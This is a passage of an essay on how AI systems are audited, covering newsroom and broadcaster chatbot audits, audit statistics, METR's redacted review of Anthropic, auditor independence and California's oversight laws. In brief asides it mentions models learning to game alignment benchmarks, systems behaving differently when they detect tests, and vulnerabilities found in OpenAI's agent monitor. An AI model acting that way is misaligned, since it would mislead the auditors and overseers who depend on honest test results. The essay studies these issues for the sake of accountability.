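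The failure rates should be read with care because the newspaper had told testers to fail a script when in doubt. This helps find faults but biases the grades toward failure. If 76 of 100 scripts failed, and an editor would have published 15 of those on reflection, the rate would be 61%, which is still far too high for a newspaper. Tani also doesn't report how many scripts were tested in each round. With 50 per round, the difference between 68% and 84% would be borderline statistically significant, so it would be hard to tell whether the changes made between rounds had any effect.

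Better statistics would not have changed the decision to launch. Tani reports no failure rate that would have stopped it, and the spokesperson's criterion was success with customers, a different measurand from the testers'. The product team had the authority to ignore the newsroom's test. Listeners were supposed to do the checking, but they had chosen a podcast partly to avoid reading the articles.

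### What 22 broadcasters found

Journalists also audit systems they don't own, as ProPublica did with COMPAS and the testers of voting information did in 2024. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tested whether AI would repeat false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

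One of the largest audits of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union carried out with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists, 271 in all, rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and opinions added by the assistant. An issue counted as "significant" if, for example, it was an inaccuracy that could materially mislead a reader.

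The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%). Several assistants still named Francis as Pope weeks after his death, and one of them gave the date of his death in the same answer.

The 45% figure doesn't describe any of the four assistants well. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers and the others in 30% to 37%, so the average without Gemini is about 34%. On accuracy alone, the rates for all four were between 18% and 22%. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends publishing only combined results because the problem affects the whole industry. In the broadcasters' audit, a combined result alone would have hidden Gemini's much higher overall rate.

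Part of Gemini's score may come from the test itself. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would include. Gemini often named the broadcaster as a source without linking to any of the broadcaster's articles, and the EBU suspects that the request caused this. Many broadcasters had also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI assistants from their articles. Both choices make sense if the measurand is how assistants treat a broadcaster's material when they have access to it, but they make the 45% a less certain estimate of what the public sees.

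### Repeats, graders and a second round

The broadcasters planned for 2,760 answers, which is 30 questions × 4 assistants × 23 sets of evaluations (the Finnish broadcaster did one set in Finnish and one in Swedish). Each assistant therefore answered each question once per set. Nobody can tell from these data whether an assistant that answered the question about the Pope incorrectly would have answered it correctly if asked again a minute later.

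This matters little for the overall figure, because random variation mostly averages out over so many answers. Disagreement between graders matters more. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% in one set to 67% in another. Each set had only about 120 answers, but chance would give a standard deviation of just

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 118) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

so it can't explain a range of 41 points. Some languages may get worse answers, or some teams may be stricter. The EBU acknowledges that differences in strictness probably contributed, and it warns against comparing countries. Judging by that range, the standard deviation between sets was about 11 points. The average of 23 sets then has a 95% range of nearly 5 points either way, compared with the 1.9 points that 2,709 independent answers would suggest.

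The broadcasters concealed which assistant had written each answer, trained the journalists with examples, and had project teams check every significant issue. But the published method includes no measure of how often two journalists gave the same answer the same rating. The checks also concentrated on answers that journalists had marked down, so they were better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors. And the journalists were judging how assistants treated the journalists' own employers, who were campaigning for tighter rules on AI companies. Hiding the assistants' names keeps the comparison between them fair, but it doesn't prevent journalists from being too strict with all four.

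The BBC, CBC, Deutsche Welle and NPR all worked in English. If each had also rated the same 50 answers, the EBU could have calculated their agreement and determined whether low ratings came from strict graders or bad answers.

The best evidence on stability is a comparison with the BBC's own earlier study. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362, collected in December 2024, to 37% of 237 in the later round. The 95% range for this 14-point fall is about 6 to 22 points, so it is too large to attribute to chance. But the BBC also changed the conditions. It used paid versions of three of the assistants in the earlier round and free versions in the later one, which would probably make the improvement look smaller than it was. It also had to choose the later questions further in advance, so they included fewer fast-moving stories, which would make the improvement look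 larger. The assistants probably did improve, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

There seems to have been no later round. The EBU (2025) announced that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still using the 45% figure in a call for regulation (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). By then the answers were more than a year old, and OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model before the study came out. According to the 2025 study, its method relied heavily on journalists and would need more development before regular use.

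### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used fewer questions and repeated them many more times. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They hand-graded the repeated answers to 22 of these questions, which covered subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was consistency, which means giving materially the same answer over time and to different wordings of a question.

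Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old rules as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases their answers were clearly inconsistent.

Daily repeats can separate an answer that varies at random from one that changed on a particular date and stayed changed, which the broadcasters' design cannot do. The weakness is the number of questions. If a chatbot gets 80% right, the choice of 22 questions alone gives a standard error of up to

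√(0.8 × 0.2 / 22) ≈ 8.5 percentage points

for questions in general, however many weeks the audit lasts. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises to publish the results in full, so other people should be able to check the grading.

### A monthly audit for a small team

A small newsroom can't recruit 271 journalists, but it can check one tool properly. If it uses AI to summarise its articles, it could pick 40 published articles, including some with difficult figures and quotes, and have the tool summarise each three times a month. An editor would mark the 120 summaries as publishable or not, using a written list of faults. The error categories in the EBU's toolkit for AI assistants would be a good starting point for the list.

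The editor should not know where a summary came from. A colleague removes names and dates, then mixes in 20 summaries from earlier months and ten that people wrote. If the editor now fails old summaries that passed before, the grading has become stricter. The human summaries show what failure rate the newsroom accepts from its own staff. The published account of the Washington Post's tests lacks this comparison. A second editor also marks 30 of the summaries to measure how often the two editors agree. The 180 marks take nine hours at three minutes each.

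The newsroom also needs a threshold before it sees the results. Suppose 10% of the summaries fail in the first few months, or 12 out of 120, and about a quarter of the variance comes from repetition, as on the benefits panel. The number of failures then varies from month to month with a standard deviation of

√(120 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1/4) ≈ 1.6

and three standard deviations above 12 is about 17, which can serve as the alarm, as on a control chart. If the true failure rate doubled to 20%, the alarm would almost certainly go off that month. If it rose to 13%, the alarm would go off only about one month in three.

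A university department that uses an AI-text detector can run a much larger panel, because nobody has to grade anything. Essays from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were almost certainly written by people, so every flag can be counted as a false positive. The department needs permission to upload the essays and should remove the students' names.

| | Newsroom with AI summaries | Department with a detector |
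|---|---|---|
| **Panel** | 40 articles | 300 old essays by second-language writers, 300 by other students |
| **Repeats** | Three a month | Two a month, or one if the scores never vary |
| **Grading** | One editor who can't see the source, a second for 30 summaries | None, since the authorship is known |
| **Log** | Date, tool, version, prompt, settings, every summary | Date, tool, version, flagging threshold, every score |
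| **Alarm** | 17 failures out of 120 | More than 6 flags in either group |

Six flags out of 300 is a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. That interval is too wide to certify the detector, but narrow enough to identify one that flags 6% of second-language writers. The old essays can't show how much AI writing the detector misses, so the department would need to have AI models write some essays and add them to the test.

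Rare but serious errors need a separate rule. If the tool invents no quotes in the 40 articles, it could still do so in up to 7% of articles. The newsroom could decide to suspend the tool after a single invented quote until someone finds the cause. It should write down beforehand who may switch the tool off, and that person should not be the one who bought it.

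## What a routine audit practice would require

A newsroom that tests its own summarising tool can also stop using it. A general practice, in which auditors regularly check systems that other organisations build or run, is harder to set up. The case for it rests on five premises:

1. Auditors can measure the important properties well enough to support a decision.
2. They can get the access they need.
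3. They are competent, and independent enough to report bad results.
4. Someone acts on the results.
5. The benefits exceed the costs.

If one of these fails, an audit can be worse than none, because people may rely on it.

### Well enough for a decision

The acceptable uncertainty in an audit depends on the decision the audit will inform. Suppose the benefits agency promises at least 80% accuracy. Its auditors test four wordings, which leaves a combined standard uncertainty of 3.7 percentage points, or about 7 points either way after doubling. A measured accuracy of 90% would then support the promise and 70% would refute it, but 82% would be inconclusive.

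Metrologists handle this with a decision rule set before the test. JCGM's guidance on conformity assessment describes a guard band, a margin between the limit and the score that counts as a pass. With a guard band of 7 points on both sides of the 80% limit, the chatbot passes at 87% or more and fails at 73% or less. For scores in between, the auditors report that they can't tell, and the agency either pays for a more precise test or accepts the risk. Auditors who may report only "pass" or "fail" have to guess in that range, and if the agency is paying them, they will probably guess in its favour.

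For some properties, no rule of this kind is possible yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" the safety of the most powerful AI systems before the science can support it. There is no settled way to measure whether such a system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game that benchmark. Companies also rarely make claims about risk precise enough for anyone to verify or refute.

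Cotra's objection is convincing for loss of control, but much less so for error rates, drift and group disparities, which auditors can measure with known, though sometimes large, uncertainty. Auditors should therefore say whether the property they are reporting on can be measured. Evaluators can still investigate properties that can't be measured and publish a reasoned judgement, as long as they don't present it as a measurement.

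### Queries, internals and records

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send queries and observe the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its intermediate computations. "Outside-the-box" access can include code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. For the benefits chatbot, they would allow these conclusions:

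| Access | What auditors can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How often answers are wrong, how much they vary, whether they have changed since last month | Why answers are wrong, and whether the system behaves differently for testers |
| Internals | Whether this is the model they tested before, and sometimes what an answer depends on | What claimants ask, and what the surrounding software adds |
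| Records | What the supplier tested, found and left out, and when versions changed | Whether the records are complete, and whether the system behaves as they describe |

Most of the audits by universities and newsrooms used only queries. Their results are hard to dismiss, because anyone with an account can repeat the test. But finding no fault tells an auditor little about the questions nobody asked, and when a fault does appear, the auditor usually can't explain it. The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 shows both the strength and the limit of testing from outside. Researchers at West Virginia University measured diesel cars' emissions on the road and found that they were far higher than in the laboratory, but the measurements didn't show why. Regulators learned the reason when the company admitted that its software recognised the official test and reduced emissions only while it was running.

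Interpreting the billions of numbers in a large model is still a research problem, so the main benefit of access to a model's internals in a routine audit is that auditors can run their own copy. They then don't have to worry about unannounced updates or other users' traffic, but they are no longer testing the product that claimants use.

Auditors can learn a lot from records with little effort. If the supplier has already tested the chatbot on disability benefits and found that it performed poorly, auditors may learn more from one document than from a month of queries. But because the records come from the organisation under audit, auditors should repeat a sample of the supplier's tests and compare the results.

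### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Few outside auditors have seen as many records as METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

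Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, until 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

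METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The main published evidence, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Few AI audits report their uncertainty this fully. The analysts' choices affected the estimate at least as much as statistical noise did.

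But a reader can't check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

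The access still revealed something that querying could not have. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording also makes sense metrologically, since uncertainties of this size make 1.97 indistinguishable from 2. The wording matters because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had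 already crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The terms of access affect how much weight a favourable review deserves. For a lighter review in October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions. But if evaluators reviewed ten such reports and found four inadequate, and companies blocked two of those four reviews, the public would see eight reviews, two of them unfavourable, and would put the share of inadequate reports at 25% instead of 40%. Announcing every review before it starts would let the public see that some were missing.

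The remedy for redaction is to let someone besides the original evaluator read the full report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the company. A second evaluator with the same access could reach a conclusion without having seen METR's. The redactions could also expire, because information that would help a competitor today will probably be stale in two years. Until one of these things happens, the public has to rely on one team's account of the redacted material.

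### Terms for the supplier's contract

A contract that required fixed versions, notice of updates, logs and a stable test interface would give the benefits agency's auditors most of what they need. The agency doesn't need the kind of access its supplier's employees have.

A fixed version means the supplier serves one dated version of the model until an agreed day and doesn't reuse its name for another. Before that day, the supplier should give perhaps a month's notice and run the old and new versions side by side. The auditors can then run the panel ten times on each version in the same week, detect a change of less than one point, and list the questions whose answers have got worse before any claimant sees the new version. The notice should also cover changes to default settings, hidden instructions and the software on the servers, because these can make answers worse even when the model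 stays the same.

Logs should record the time, the version, the settings, the full question and answer, and whether a length limit cut the answer off. The agency can keep logs of panel runs indefinitely. Logs of real conversations contain claimants' personal details, so the agency should delete most of them fairly soon, although this makes old complaints harder to investigate.

A stable test interface lets the auditors submit the panel automatically, in a format that doesn't change every few months, through the same searches, instructions and safeguards as the public website. Its drawback is that the supplier can tell which requests are tests, as Volkswagen's software could. The auditors can guard against this by sending 100 of the panel questions through ordinary accounts as well. The difference between the two scores then has a run-to-run standard deviation of

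√(2 × 0.0375 / 100) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

so a gap of more than about 5.5 points would be suspicious. To find smaller gaps, they would have to repeat the comparison.

A single agency has little power to get such terms from a large supplier, but a central purchasing office that buys for hundreds of agencies has more.

### Who pays the auditor

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan wrote California's new law on AI auditors. She said evaluators had told her that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in" (*‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, CalMatters, in Lost Coast Outpost, 2026).

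Refusing payment doesn't free an evaluator from pressure. METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, but it accepted free tokens for using the company's models, mostly to analyse data. It has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator needs access to do its work, so a company can exert pressure by withholding it, much as a client can by withholding a fee. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Job offers are another source of pressure. One member of the team had declined an offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

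Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Whatever the reason, a company that can cancel a check can keep its result out of the report without redacting anything. An audit agreement should therefore fix the list of questions at the start and require the company to explain publicly why it withdrew any of them.

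Evaluators that depend on developers for access do sometimes criticise them publicly. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that the report cited. This is encouraging, though it can't show what other evaluators have left out.

The best experimental evidence on who should pay auditors comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of several hundred plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and measured some of the pollution again as a check. In the second year they also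 paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Regulators could do the same for hiring software or benefits chatbots. Organisations would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign the auditors, and it would repeat one audit in ten. An auditor who falsified 20 results would escape every check with a probability of only

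0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

provided that the repeat audit is good enough to expose a false result. For the most advanced models, random assignment would do less, because only a handful of organisations are able to evaluate them, and they all want to be invited back.

### Accreditation and agreement between auditors

An independent auditor can still be incompetent. Other industries deal with this through accreditation, in which a recognised body inspects a laboratory and confirms that it can do the tests it offers. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to be impartial, evaluate the uncertainty of its results, and compare its work with other laboratories' where it can. When the laboratory declares that something has passed, it has to document its decision rule. An AI testing laboratory that followed this standard would have to do most of what the benefits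 auditors do.

Two newer standards deal specifically with how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments for AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against it. A 42001 certificate shows only that a supplier manages its AI systems in an orderly way, though a buyer could easily mistake it for evidence that the supplier's chatbot is accurate.

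Inspecting a laboratory's procedures is also an indirect way to find out whether its results are right. A proficiency test is more direct. An organiser sends every laboratory the same material, for which it knows the right result. This could be 2,000 stored chatbot answers, of which senior caseworkers have marked 17.5% as wrong. Each laboratory reports an error rate, and the organiser calculates

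z = (reported rate − reference rate) / σ

where σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable, for example 2 points. A laboratory that reports 19% gets a z-score of 0.75. One that reports 24% gets 3.25. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 means that the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

This tests only the grading. To test the rest, the organiser could give auditors a chatbot with planted faults, let each write its own panel, and count how many faults each finds. Regulators should want such evidence before they rely on auditors, because the two official reviews of the same published hiring audits in New York agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

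### Proposals to make evaluators mandatory

California has gone furthest towards a profession of AI auditors, with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

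On 18 November the state published recommendations for compulsory independent oversight. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. In an emergency it could order a company to shut down a model. It could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

These recommendations are not law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing the most advanced AI, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using existing powers.

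Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter supporting standards for evaluators, and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The statement, the letter and the accord do not create any legal duty.

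A legal duty would solve part of the access problem, because a company could no longer shut out every critical evaluator. It could also increase demand for audits faster than competent auditors and valid methods become available. New York City's law required bias audits but allowed test data that revealed nothing about the software. California could avoid this by requiring auditors to pass a proficiency test before registering and to list every audit they begin, including unpublished ones.

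### Which audits led to change

In *AI auditing* (2024), Abeba Birhane and four colleagues reviewed AI audits by academics, journalists, regulators, consultants and others. They found that only some of the audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and that whether an audit did so depended on the institutions around it as well as its methods.

The best-documented success of an audit involves software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women that were 17.7 to 30.4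 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

This suggests that naming companies publicly puts pressure on them, but the companies were not chosen at random, and those that improved may have differed in other ways. The repeat test also used the same photographs, so some of the improvement may have been specific to those images. But without a repeat test, nobody outside the companies would have known whether the new versions were better.

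Audits often lack repeat tests. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. An audit contract could set aside money for repeat tests, since an auditor who has to ask for more money later may not get it.

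Audits also need someone who can act on the findings or press others to do so. A regulator acted on the airlines' data about SABRE, and the maker of the hospital algorithm worked with the researchers who had criticised it. The Washington Post's testers had no outside pressure behind them and no authority to stop a launch.

A precise claim makes it easier to act on a result. Owotogbe and colleagues study audits of robustness, which means whether a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. They say a robustness claim has to identify the system, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. "The chatbot stays above 80% accuracy when claimants misspell the names of benefits" defines what would count as a failure, whereas "the chatbot is robust" doesn't commit the agency to any particular result. The precise claim also limits what a success means, because evidence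 about misspellings doesn't show what happens when a supplier changes the servers.

To find out what else such an audit needs, the researchers screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and derived 43 requirements from them. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree", and the researchers classed support for 41 of the requirements as strong. A 44th requirement, about components that outside suppliers control, came from the practitioners' comments. It would probably have been among the most important for the benefits agency, because the agency rents its model.

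High agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is easy to call a requirement sensible without having to pay for it. People who had to pay for all 44 might drop many of them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits. Until someone does, the list is best used to check whether an audit plan has left something out.

### What an audit costs, and whom it helps

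Suppose the benefits agency spends £100,000 a year on its panel, the caseworkers' marking and the auditors' time. Ten thousand people a month use the chatbot. An update lowers its accuracy by four points, so 400 more people a month get a wrong answer, and a quarter of those lose a benefit worth £1,000. If complaints would have exposed the fault after six months and the weekly panel exposes it after one, the audit saves

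5 months × 100 people × £1,000 = £500,000

It therefore pays for itself if such a fault occurs more than once in five years. That seems plausible because suppliers often change their models, though most changes do no such harm. Every figure in this calculation is a guess, and the agency would have to substitute its own figures.

The £500,000 goes to claimants, however, so the agency pays £100,000 for the audit and then another £500,000 in benefits it would otherwise have kept. If its managers look only at their own budget, they will never commission the audit. An employer has a similar problem, because most of the harm from its software's wrongful rejections falls on the applicants. This is the main economic argument for making some audits compulsory or paying for them with outside money.

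A sceptic might prefer that the agency spend the £100,000 on two or three caseworkers to answer difficult questions in person. The agency would still need some measurement to know which questions to give them, but a panel of 100 questions a month might be enough, instead of 400 a week. For a tool that tidies up meeting notes, twenty minutes of spot checks a month is probably enough. At the other extreme, METR needed about 28 person-weeks to study one question at one company.

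### Comfort without knowledge

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, would doubt that all this produces much knowledge. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and public services. Auditors can't inspect everything these organisations do, so they check their internal controls. The organisations respond by producing what auditors can check, such as targets, files and signatures. This reassures the public, but nobody learns much about whether patients or students are better off. Scandals don't discredit the practice, because people blame the particular auditor and demand more audits.

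Much of this already applies to AI, as the management certificates and New York's bias audits show. Power also noted how little anyone knows about the benefits of auditing. No trial seems to have compared AI systems with and without routine audits, so the case for such audits rests on reasoning, examples and evidence from other industries.

A good measurement can also become less accurate once people have a reason to raise the score. If the agency's managers earn a bonus for the panel score, they will tune the chatbot's instructions to the 400 questions. Its score might rise to 92.5% while claimants still get the right answer 82.5% of the time. This can happen without any cheating, because managers should fix the mistakes that the panel reveals.

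Some organisations want an audit mainly to protect themselves from blame. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. At least two of the factories inside had passed audits that covered working conditions but not the building's structure. Buyers could truthfully say that auditors had checked their suppliers. An AI company could likewise truthfully say that its software had passed a bias audit, even if the software gave everybody wrong answers equally often.

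To limit tuning, the auditors can replace 100 of the panel questions every quarter and compare the scores on the new and old questions. The difference has a standard error of more than 4 points, so this comparison would probably reveal a 10-point inflation within a quarter or two, but not a 3-point one. Replacing questions also interrupts the control chart, so the auditors should run the old and new panels together once and start a new baseline. Replacing questions does not help if the measurand itself is the problem, for example if the chatbot answers correctly but the agency makes its application form harder to fill in.

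Auditors can make audits harder to use as cover by beginning every report with what they did not test. The contract can also forbid the agency from publishing the verdict without that statement and its uncertainty. Journalists and politicians may still shorten the verdict to "passed".

Power's objection means that the audit itself needs checking. Once or twice a year, someone outside the audit team could secretly plant a fault in a copy of the chatbot and see whether the auditors notice. If they catch ten planted faults out of ten, their detection rate for such faults is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. The agency could also list the decisions that the audit changed, and redesign or abolish the audit if the list is still empty after three years. An empty list might mean that the chatbot had no faults, but if the auditors also missed the planted ones, the agency would know that it had been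 paying for an audit that only provided reassurance. These checks give some evidence of whether the audit works, though planted faults will resemble the ones people have already thought of.

None of this forces a manager to act, but the agency can write down in advance which result requires suspending the chatbot and who must suspend it, and require that person to publish the reasons for any exception. A determined manager can still publish a poor reason and keep the chatbot running, which leaves a regulator, a court or the newspapers to challenge the decision.
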